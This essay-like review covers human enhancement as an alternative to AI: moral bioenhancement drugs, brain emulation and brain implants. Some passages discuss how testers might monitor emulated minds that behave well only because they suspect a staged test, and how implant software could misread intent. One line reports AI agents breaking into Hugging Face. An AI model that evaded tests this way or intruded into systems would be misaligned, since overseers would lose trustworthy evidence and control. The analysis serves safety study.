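Harris takes his main objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, people are free because they can know what is good and still not do it. If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, good behaviour would no longer be a choice and so would not be virtuous. He also doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad emotions. A strong aversion to people who torture our friends is part of morality, and a drug that dulled racial hatred might dull that aversion too. Since prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, he would rather rely on education and cognitive enhancement.

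Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are naturally kind are no less free than people who struggle to behave well. A treated person would still weigh reasons, but good reasons would move them more. They doubt that knowledge is enough, because people often know what they ought to do and fail to do it. For example, doctors can lower a paedophile's sex drive with hormones, and Persson and Savulescu know of no cognitive treatment that works as well.

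A treatment can leave people acting for reasons and still restrict their freedom, as a drug that made them obedient would. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas suggests that implanting a powerful new desire to give to charity may override a person's true self, while weakening a bias, or a temptation to act against the person's own sincere judgement, does not seem to restrict their freedom in the same way.

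Persson and Savulescu disagree with Harris more sharply about the God Machine, a thought experiment they defend in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). The machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind without their noticing. It doesn't prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Harris finds the idea "horrific". Persson and Savulescu think the freedom to commit the acts it prevents is worth very little compared with the harm to the victims. They don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives.

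In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow objects that the machine could make people unfree even though it would intervene only when they chose to act immorally. On the theory of freedom he uses, people are unfree if someone else has the power to dominate them. For present purposes, this seems a stronger objection than Harris's, because the virtue of the restrained person, which concerns Harris, matters little when that person could kill millions. Sparrow's objection is about whoever controls the restraint, and that person or group would hold the kind of unchecked power that a safeguard should prevent.

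### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour, is the best-known candidate for a moral drug. In 2005 Ernst Fehr's team at the University of Zurich tested it with a trust game. An investor decides how much money to hand to a stranger, the experimenters triple it, and the stranger decides how much to give back. Of 58 male investors, half had inhaled oxytocin and half a placebo. The oxytocin group handed over 17% more on average, and 13 of its 29 members handed over everything, compared with 6 of 29 in the placebo group. But strangers who had inhaled oxytocin returned no more money than those who had inhaled a placebo. The hormone seemed to make people more willing to trust others but not more trustworthy, which is what other people need an enhanced person to be.

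Even the effect on trust proved unreliable. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2022 review of the evidence, notes that an earlier review had counted six failed replications by 2015. That year, in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues reported two more failures. They measured trust by how far participants left open an envelope of confidential information about themselves. In *What makes us trust another person?*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues, including Fehr, report a later and much larger trial of 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp, half of whom received oxytocin. They conclude that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

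They did see a possible effect in men who were not very trusting, and tested this in a new trial. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (August 2026), 359 such men received oxytocin or a placebo, and the oxytocin group entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger. When comparable men from the earlier trial were added, for a total of 578, the difference was almost 17%. The researchers had fixed their hypothesis in advance, which makes the result more credible than most in this field. The result is narrow, however. The effect was no larger in the least trusting men, and nobody yet knows whether it occurs in women.

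Another replication, however, found no meaningful effect on trust. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Charlotte Kroll and colleagues tested 211 people and pooled their data with data from 321 people in the earlier trial. Oxytocin's effects on generosity may depend on childhood experiences. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which a dose increased donations from adults who had experienced more adversity as children.

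### Favouritism towards one's own group

Oxytocin may also make people kinder mainly to their own group. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* describes three experiments in which Carsten De Dreu and colleagues compared oxytocin with a placebo in games between rival groups. Participants on oxytocin showed more trust and love for their own group but no more hatred of the other. In a similar study, Dutch participants on oxytocin expressed more liking for Dutch people.

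Favouritism can still hurt outsiders when the groups compete. *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) reports a double-blind experiment in which men made choices that affected their own earnings, their group's and a rival group's. Oxytocin made the men less willing to cooperate with the rivals when their own group was vulnerable.

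The evidence that oxytocin makes people favor their own group is mixed. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain and another in which it increased cooperation with both people's own group and outsiders when the groups weren't competing. But a drug that has this effect would be a poor choice for enhanced people, who might come to see one another as their group and everyone else as outsiders.

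### Serotonin and the price of harm

Experiments on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, come closer to measuring concern for others. Molly Crockett and colleagues compared citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity, with a placebo and another drug in healthy volunteers. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports that volunteers on citalopram were more likely to call it forbidden to kill one innocent person to save five, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid. The effect was stronger in people who already had a lot of empathy, so the drug would do least for people with little empathy, whose motives cause the most concern.

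In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Crockett's team offered 175 people money in exchange for real electric shocks, some to themselves and some to an anonymous stranger. The choices showed how much money each person would give up to prevent one shock.

| Drug | To spare oneself a shock | To spare a stranger a shock |
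|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | about 35p | about 35p |

People on a placebo paid more to spare a stranger from harm than to spare themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by around 70%, so it seems to have increased dislike of harm in general rather than concern for others. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger. Many stimulants that people take to concentrate also raise dopamine activity. The experiment did not test these stimulants, but it gives a reason to check whether drugs that sharpen thinking also make people less considerate.

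### Who sets the standard

Citalopram did not obviously make anyone more moral. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, might say that the treated volunteers gave the wrong answer when they refused to kill one person to save five. The same volunteers played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. On citalopram they rejected fewer unfair offers, which spared the other player a loss but let unfairness go unpunished. Persson and Savulescu regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core moral dispositions, and citalopram may have strengthened altruism while weakening the sense of justice.

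Somebody would have to decide whether a biological change to moral motives was an improvement, and the people deciding would not have had the treatment. If human moral judgement is poor enough to need biological treatment, it may also be too poor to choose the right one. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found six main topics of dispute, including whether people could ever agree on the content of moral enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view of disability scholars that humanity is no better placed to choose which traits to promote than it was at the height of the eugenics movement.

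Persson and Savulescu partly answer this by arguing that most people can recognise better conduct than they manage themselves, so the judges need only know what is right, even if they often fail to do it. Moral enhancement would then strengthen people's motivation to do what they already believe they should. This works for wrongs that nearly everyone recognises, such as torturing a child. It does not help where sincere people disagree, and it could make a fanatic more dangerous. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes making people more motivated to be moral from ensuring that their morality improves. Persson and Savulescu accept that good conduct also needs sound judgement, which again raises the question of whose judgement is sound.

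Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly review which acts the God Machine prevents. Some acts, such as killing innocent people who do not consent, would always be forbidden, and others would always be allowed. If members were about to vote to change these permanent rules, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise through elections. But the arrangement is a political form of goal stability and shares its weakness, which is that it can preserve bad values as well as good ones. An assembly of slaveholders could have used it to make owning slaves a permanent right.

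Treating the judges first would not solve the problem, because unimproved people would have to choose their treatment. The treated judges' approval of the result would not settle the matter either, because Agar's point about radical enhancement also applies here.

### Who should benefit from the change

In 2025 the writer Kyle Munkittrick proposed principles for "enhancement alignment", one of which is that the person who is changed should benefit most. The rule guards against using people as tools. This is an obvious risk in armies, where soldiers who refuse an enhancement may damage their careers, so their consent is less free than it seems.

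Moral enhancement appears to break this rule. If a drug makes someone more generous, most of the benefit goes to the people they help. Rueda makes this point about genetic methods in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, and adds that morally enhanced people might still benefit indirectly from living in a better society. But that benefit comes almost entirely from other people's treatment. On the invented figures, one person's treatment reduces the yearly risk of catastrophe by at most one in a hundred million. A selfish person would therefore want everyone else to take the drug but not bother to take it themselves.

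A defender could reply that a good character greatly benefits the person who has it. This is plausible for someone who wants to be kinder and keeps failing. If it also applied to people who don't want the treatment, the rule would permit almost any moral treatment a government chose to impose, and would protect nobody. The rule might better fit a package in which adults receive cognitive enhancement on condition that they also accept a moral treatment, because they might then gain more overall than anyone else, but a clinic could not make such a bargain with an embryo.

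### Whether any tested treatment could be a safeguard

Nothing researchers have tested so far could safely restrain an enhanced person. The oxytocin and citalopram experiments measured short-term effects on choices about small sums of money, brief pain or imaginary dilemmas. None followed people whose intelligence or power was rising. A person could also stop taking a drug, and would be most likely to stop once their values had begun to drift. Genetic changes would be harder to undo, but nobody has identified edits that reliably make people kinder. Brain implants sometimes change a patient's personality, but researchers are far from being able to use them to improve it in a chosen direction.

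A drug might still be useful as a voluntary precaution. Someone who valued kindness and feared losing it could take the drug during enhancement and ask unenhanced friends to watch for changes. This would be an extra protection for people who were already fairly safe.

Proving that a treatment prevents catastrophes would be harder still, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose ten million people took a treatment that cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 9.5% to 1%. Even without treatment, there would be a 5% chance of thirty years passing with no catastrophe, so observers would have to wait about that long to be reasonably confident that it worked. If it didn't work, a catastrophe would probably happen before they found out. Researchers would have to rely on everyday behaviour instead, such as honesty when nobody is watching or care for people who can't repay it, and nobody knows how well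 that predicts what someone would do with the power to kill millions.

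## A scanned human brain run as software

An emulation is a working software copy of one person's brain. Researchers could give it great power a thousand times over and see what it does each time, which no drug trial can do with a person.

An emulation is a borderline case for the theory of self-enhancement. An accurate copy would have a human character, with the memories and attachments of the person it came from. But whoever controls the computer could copy it, pause it, speed it up or edit it like any other program. It would therefore have the access to its own workings that the theory assumes machines have, but it would lack the clearly written goals that the theory also assumes.

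### How to turn a brain into a program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work in roughly these steps:

1. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of as many of its neurons as they can.
2. After its death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
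3. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses where they pass signals to one another.
4. Researchers write equations for when each neuron fires, use the recordings to set the unknown values, and connect the network to a real or simulated body.

The second step destroys the brain, so with present methods nobody could be scanned this way and live.

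Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which produces the right behaviour without the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for safety because a simulation could behave kindly in every familiar situation but quite differently in a new one.

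| Nervous system | Part mapped | Size of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, female | Whole brain | 139,255 neurons, about 50 million synapses |
| Fruit fly, female | Brain and nerve cord | 172,433 neurons, 35.7 million synapses |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 neurons |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses |
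| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | About 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 |

The male fly map appeared in September 2026 and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

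Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings in mice cover about 1% of the brain. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and chemistry.

Simulated flies show how far this inference can go. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated one that walked and groomed itself, controlled by 139,255 model neurons. It could not form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). For *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a larger network and gave it an earlier model's settings instead of training it. Simulated smells drove the network's sensory neurons, and its leg neurons moved a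 virtual body. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources behind walls. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. A fixed rule turned the leg neurons' activity into steps, so the experiment mainly tested steering. The fly also learned to avoid a smell after the researchers added a rule that dopamine weakens certain synapses.

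The model's errors are at least as informative. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one layer of the fly's memory centre, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Software had also predicted the wrong chemical messenger for a large neuron that normally quietens those cells, so in the model it excited them. Stimulating a steering neuron drove the legs on its own side harder, which turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Minnick and colleagues could recognise these errors because other scientists had spent decades studying the same neurons in living flies, but nobody has a comparable record of the neurons behind human compassion.

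Some projects aim for less than an emulation. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). If the twin produces the right outputs without the right internal causes, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Yudkowsky on scanning people and upgrading them

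Some people who fear AI might prefer to scan individual humans into computers and then upgrade them slowly until they are superintelligent. Yudkowsky (2008) discussed this plan in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Part of the chapter appears in the blog post *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009). He asks whether the plan is possible before asking whether it is desirable, so that nobody becomes attached to an option that doesn't exist.

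His main point about feasibility is that an emulation needs far more computing power than the brain itself has, because it must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly says that a modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed if it simulates every transistor. Anyone with enough hardware for an emulated person would therefore have more than enough for an AI of similar ability, if they knew how to write one. This makes it hard to complete the plan before anyone builds AI. By 2026 emulation had plainly not come first, since AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems while the best brain models were of flies.

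Yudkowsky objected to taking it for granted that augmenting people would be easier and safer than building a friendly AI, but he did not claim much confidence that the reverse was true. He wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found a method of augmentation that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. At the end of the chapter, he predicted that building a 747 from scratch would prove easier than scaling up a bird or grafting jet engines onto it. This comparison is about difficulty, and a machine that is easier to build may still be harder to control. By 2025 he was recommending modest human enhancement.

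*Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises three reasons the book examines for thinking emulations safer than AI. First, people understand human behaviour better than that of an unfamiliar machine, but this understanding may not extend to a modified human mind. Second, an emulation might inherit human values, but a copy good enough for paid work may not be accurate enough to preserve them, and human values are not always kind. Third, the transition to emulations might be more gradual, which would leave time to respond but make a contest between rival powers more likely. Emulated people might later build AI anyway, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. The second might be easier to manage, because the emulations would already think fast and be closer in ability to the new machines.

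### Copies with distorted motives

In The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that crude emulation would arrive before accurate emulation and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Benson-Tilsen explains how this could happen in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Researchers who cannot measure how some part of the brain works will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning and keep whatever makes the whole system perform well. Many algorithms could do that, but only a few would resemble the human one. The copy might seem human for thirty seconds and then slowly become less human as artificial learning rules reshaped it.

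Motives may be especially hard to copy. The commenter who mentioned Pong thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, while innate drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different, such as tracking loneliness. The commenter estimates that scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing three thousand would take three centuries. If this is right, researchers could copy a person's ability to learn long before they could copy what makes that person care about others.

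A copy that lacked long-term learning would be safer but not much use. Benson-Tilsen compares a model that reproduces only the brain's fast electrical signals to a person who lasts one minute, and thinks it would be about as useful as a modern language model. He is more worried about projects that partly succeed, because AI companies could use their discoveries without the rest of the human mind. He thinks solving 5% to 95% of the problem would be harmful, but that a true human emulation would probably be worth its risks. Researchers already design controllers from brain maps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes one whose architecture is the fly connectome. This is far from copying human intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen's impression is that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far.

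The commenter agrees about projects that aim at complete emulations but wants more mapping of the brain regions behind innate drives. These maps could show how compassion works, and most of that knowledge would not help anyone build a more capable AI. Benson-Tilsen doubts that research that avoids the core of intelligence can explain how a mind keeps good motives while it changes itself.

### Edits and selection among copies

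Even a perfect copy might not keep its values for long. Benson-Tilsen warns that an emulated person could accidentally damage their own values while trying to become more intelligent, or could be corrupted by power. Such a person would be very powerful and cut off from ordinary human life. An emulation that works alone for what feels like years might, for example, be tempted to edit itself to feel less lonely, and nobody knows whether that would also weaken its concern for other people.

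Employers could change the population of emulations by choosing which ones to copy, without editing any of them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that this would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are each willing to die for the group's aims.

Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted, which would make them more useful to employers, even for ordinary office work, than emulations that feared deletion and tried to escape. People vary greatly in how well they work from hour to hour, so an employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Employers could also try different teaching methods or changes to the software on thousands of copies, keep the best performer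 as the template for the next round and delete the others. Most changes to the software would probably cause mental illness or impairment, but a few might help.

Some people already have views that could make them willing to be deleted. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion in the way that soldiers accept dying for their country.

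Such people could be rare at first. But if a superorganism started as one emulation in a million and grew 10% every two weeks relative to the other emulations, it would make up half the population in less than six years. These figures are invented, but Shulman cites economic models in which an emulation economy doubles every few weeks. Competition would also push wages down to the cost of renting a computer, so emulations that refused to be deleted might be unable to afford to keep running. Governments could forbid these practices, but a country that did so might fall behind countries that allowed them.

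Superorganisms could also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism might regard it as routine because it could replace the dead with new copies.

Its unity could also be useful. A government could staff its police and army with copies of one trusted person, then delete and replace each copy before its views could change. This would keep the copies' goals stable without the foresight that the theorems on self-modification rely on. Rival governments could inspect each other using joint teams of emulations, regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state so that they forgot any secrets they had seen. Shulman thinks such methods could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or a liberal constitution, but also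 a permanent totalitarian regime. He therefore recommends choosing, testing and educating the first emulations with great care.

His argument is strongest where competition is fierce and emulations are cheap to copy. It is weaker if early emulations are expensive or if a few governments control the hardware, though in the second case those governments would hold power that others could not check.

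### Whether emulation is safer early and in the open

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation is safer if it comes early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start, which would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

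The first recommendation is now somewhat less compelling, because processors have kept improving while emulation remains far away. Running small brains is already easy by comparison. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a network of 166,700 fly neurons on a single chip. The second recommendation conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's view that nobody could copy a brain successfully without learning a lot about how it works. The flaws in the simulated fly suggest he is right, since the researchers needed to know about real flies to find them.

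Eckersley and Sandberg also link the danger to computer security. If owners can protect their processors, publishing the methods would make emulation safer. If attackers can easily steal processing time, openness could be more dangerous and emulation could upset the balance of power between countries. They leaned towards open research. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which makes open research harder to recommend, because a thief who copied an emulated person could run and edit the copy anywhere.

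### Saved versions and repeated tests

Software also allows protections that surgery doesn't, the simplest of which is to save the emulation before each change. In the earlier example, ten enhancements that each had a 5% risk of reversing the subject's values led to a 40% chance of losing those values. Suppose testers detect nine in ten reversals, never reject a sound change, and restore the saved version whenever they find a fault. The chance that the values are lost after ten accepted changes then falls to about 5%.

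This depends on how good the tests are. Shulman suggests psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Each trial can begin from the same saved state, so the subject never learns from earlier trials. If 3,000 copies had a staged chance to betray someone and none did, testers could be about 95% confident that the rate in such situations was below one in a thousand. They could also study the slow effects of power by running the subject at a thousand times normal speed, so that ten years in office would take less than four days, though they would have to simulate everybody the subject met.

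The tests would miss some faults no matter how often they were repeated. A subject who suspected the situation was staged might behave well for that reason, and greater intelligence would make this more likely. If the tests never covered how the subject treats people it no longer needs, 3,000 clean results would show nothing about that.

Testers would also want to compare the emulation with the original person, but scanning would have destroyed the original brain. Relatives and records might reveal an obvious change of character, but perhaps not a subtle one. Later edits would be easier to judge, because an unedited copy could keep running for comparison. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that even a replica would diverge from its original over time. Testers could therefore run two unedited copies to see how much they diverge through ordinary experience, then check whether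 the edited copy differs from them by more than that.

Another person or institution would have to keep the saved version, since a subject whose values had reversed would not want to be restored to it. The keeper could then undo any change of mind it disliked, including a moral improvement.

### What testers may do to a person

Whether any of this is permissible depends partly on whether emulations have moral status, a question that will arise first for animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers their status uncertain and proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The same analogy, applied to people, would rule out most of the experiments that make emulation look safe, such as driving a thousand emulated people mad to find a better way of teaching the next one.

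Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* warns that courts could treat an emulated human as a non-person that others could edit destructively. Sandberg adds in the article that an emulation might have rights and still lead a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. The people running it would then have to decide whether to switch it off or store it indefinitely. The article also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run at normal speed.

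Saving a copy harms nobody while the copy stays inactive, so it is the easiest of these tools to defend. Restoring it is harder to justify, because the current person would disappear. Someone might agree to be restored before an enhancement and object afterwards. If the changed person is dangerous, their earlier consent is a fairly strong reason to pause them. Pausing would usually be enough without restoring the copy, and it would leave time to find out whether their earlier or later view is right.

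Repeated tests make the problem of consent larger. If each of the 3,000 trials lasted an hour and ended in deletion, the testers would have ended 3,000 short lives or erased 3,000 hours of memory, depending on which view of survival is correct. Every copy would remember volunteering, but might change its mind when it learned it was about to be deleted. Human volunteers can normally leave an experiment. For a copy, leaving would mean continuing to run at somebody's expense, or at least staying in storage. A laboratory could avoid most objections by recruiting only people who sincerely do not mind deletion. But Shulman expects these people to form superorganisms, and the laboratory would be making them the first emulations.

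## Implants that connect brains to computers

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine, and some devices also send signals back into the brain. An implant leaves the original brain in place, so nobody has to destroy a brain to scan it or decide whether a copy has rights. Current trials involve people who are ill or injured, but several companies hope to sell implants to healthy people later. Some of these companies' founders think that merging with machines would keep people in control of the machines.

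### From electrodes to actions

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. An electrode right beside a neuron can detect its individual pulses, while one outside the brain's covering or inside a blood vessel detects only the blurred activity of many cells. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement.

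Arbaugh moves a cursor by intending to move it. In the simplest kind of decoder, software counts the pulses at each electrode over a fraction of a second and calculates the cursor's velocity as a weighted sum:

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the rate of pulses at one electrode and w is the weight the software gives it. Researchers find the weights by asking the person to imagine following a moving target and fitting the weighted sum to the target's known motion. Speech decoders estimate many times a second which speech sound the person is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words, so it has some influence on what the person appears to have said.

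Writing to the brain is much cruder than reading from it. A small current makes the neurons around an electrode fire, which can produce a feeling of touch or a flash of light. But it excites many cells together, so it cannot convey a specific thought. Research & Development World warns that writing durable skills into a brain is a different problem from reading intentions. One device can do some of both. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that a stroke patient controlled a computer with an implant from the German company CorTec that was also stimulating the brain to help movement recover.

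### The trials so far

| Implant | Position | Electrodes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 |
| Synchron Stentrode, first version | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | 10 |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | 421 | First person in June 2026 |
| NEO (Neuracle and Tsinghua University) | On the brain's outer covering | 8 | First person in 2023 |
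| Beinao-1 (Beijing) | On the brain's outer covering | 128 | 5 by mid-2025 |
| StairMed (Shanghai) | In the cortex | 64 | First person in March 2025 |

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has not announced how many people will take part or for how long.

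Synchron's implant reaches the brain through the jugular vein, without opening the skull. In June 2026 Synchron was preparing its own pivotal trial with $200 million in new funding, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). In November it stopped enrolling patients for the implant's second version because of a problem with the wire between the electrodes and the electronics. 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that the company had found no danger to patients, and that one person had used the first version for more than five years.

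Engineers often measure an implant's speed by having the user pick squares on a grid. With N squares, each correct choice counts for log₂(N − 1) bits, and each wrong choice cancels a correct one. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, equivalent to about 49 correct choices a minute, after subtracting errors, on a grid of 900 squares. He was still trying to beat the company's engineers, who used an ordinary mouse.

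Speech can be more useful even at a lower bit rate. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, received 256 electrodes in the academic BrainGate trial and can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). In results from 2024, he spoke at about 32 words a minute. That is only 3 bits per second if each letter of English carries about one bit, but he can still hold a conversation.

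Paradromics' *Platform* advertises more than 200 bits per second, "20x faster than any other BCI technology". The company obtained that figure by playing tones to sheep and working out from activity in their auditory cortex which tones they had heard. This shows how much information the electrodes can carry, but the sheep were not deciding or expressing anything. The company's first human participant chose her own words in September 2026, but Paradromics gave no bit rate for her.

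Nobody knows how safe these devices are over decades. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and often lose track of patients. Tu declines to call any design generally safe. Paradromics has four years of stable recordings from only two sheep.

Other companies want to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph instead sends ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million for a similar approach. Merge Labs has $252 million and a harder plan, to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more clearly. Core Memory's *OpenAI and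 Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* points out that this would probably need a gene therapy, and that none can yet spread widely enough through the brain.

### The argument for merging

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, argued for merging people with AI in a 2017 essay. He expected people to build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first, and thought that two different species would come into conflict. The Debrief quotes his conclusion that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his description of the alternative, in which people become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. The article considers the merger itself a form of extinction.

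Other founders put it more gently. Alex Blania of Merge Labs told Core Memory that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself because it makes this technology meaningful to us". Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, says the company is building "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI".

Altman's argument gives people a reason to want a merger, but it doesn't show that the human part would be in charge afterwards. His definition of a merger is so loose that becoming close friends with a chatbot would count. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him saying he "would definitely not sew something to my brain" but might want a "read-only" device. Such a device would let him give orders faster, but it wouldn't help him judge whether the orders were wise or whether the machine had carried them out honestly.

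The safety of these implants also depends on the software that interprets brain signals. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects the devices to rely on "AI operating systems that can interpret intent". When a signal is faint, the software has to guess what the user intends, and the user may not notice if its guesses favour what the developer wants. Someone who can act only through such an AI therefore depends on it already being aligned.

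### The brain as the bottleneck

Apart from the surgical risk, Bostrom doubts that implants are a promising route to superintelligence because a faster connection would not speed up the brain's own processing, which is the slow step. The retina alone already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second. He also argues that each brain stores ideas in its own pattern of connections, so nobody can simply copy a concept from a computer or another person into the right neurons.

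In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate how fast people process information when they perform a task. A good typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. They found similar rates for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and for memorising a shuffled pack of cards. They predict that Musk would communicate through a Neuralink device at about the same rate, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

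Sauerbrei and Pruszynski reply in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the 10-bit figure counts only deliberate choices. A person walking across a rough field constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking. The total also depends on which alternatives the researcher counts, because a typist's finger could land in many places that all produce the same letter. These are good objections to treating 10 bits per second as a limit on the whole brain. They suggest that an implant might one day let someone control a complicated robot body as fluently as their own, but they give much less support to the argument about command, which depends on deliberate judgement.

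A machine that makes 1,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no decisions a second produces 1,000 bits per second. A person who can manage 10 bits per second could settle at most 1% of those decisions, however fast the implant. The person could instead set goals and leave the details to the machine, as commanders do with subordinates. But the machine would then have to pursue those goals faithfully without supervision, which is the alignment problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

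Commenters on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* thought Bostrom too dismissive of implants. One suggested that a chess player with an implant could get a computer's evaluation of a move within milliseconds, without having to type the move in. The same commenter expected people to hand over more and more of their thinking to the machine until the organic brain was a tiny part of the whole. If the machine part began equal to the brain and doubled in capacity every year, the brain would supply about 0.1% of the total after ten years. The brain could still control the machine part, but it would need some way to check what that part was doing.

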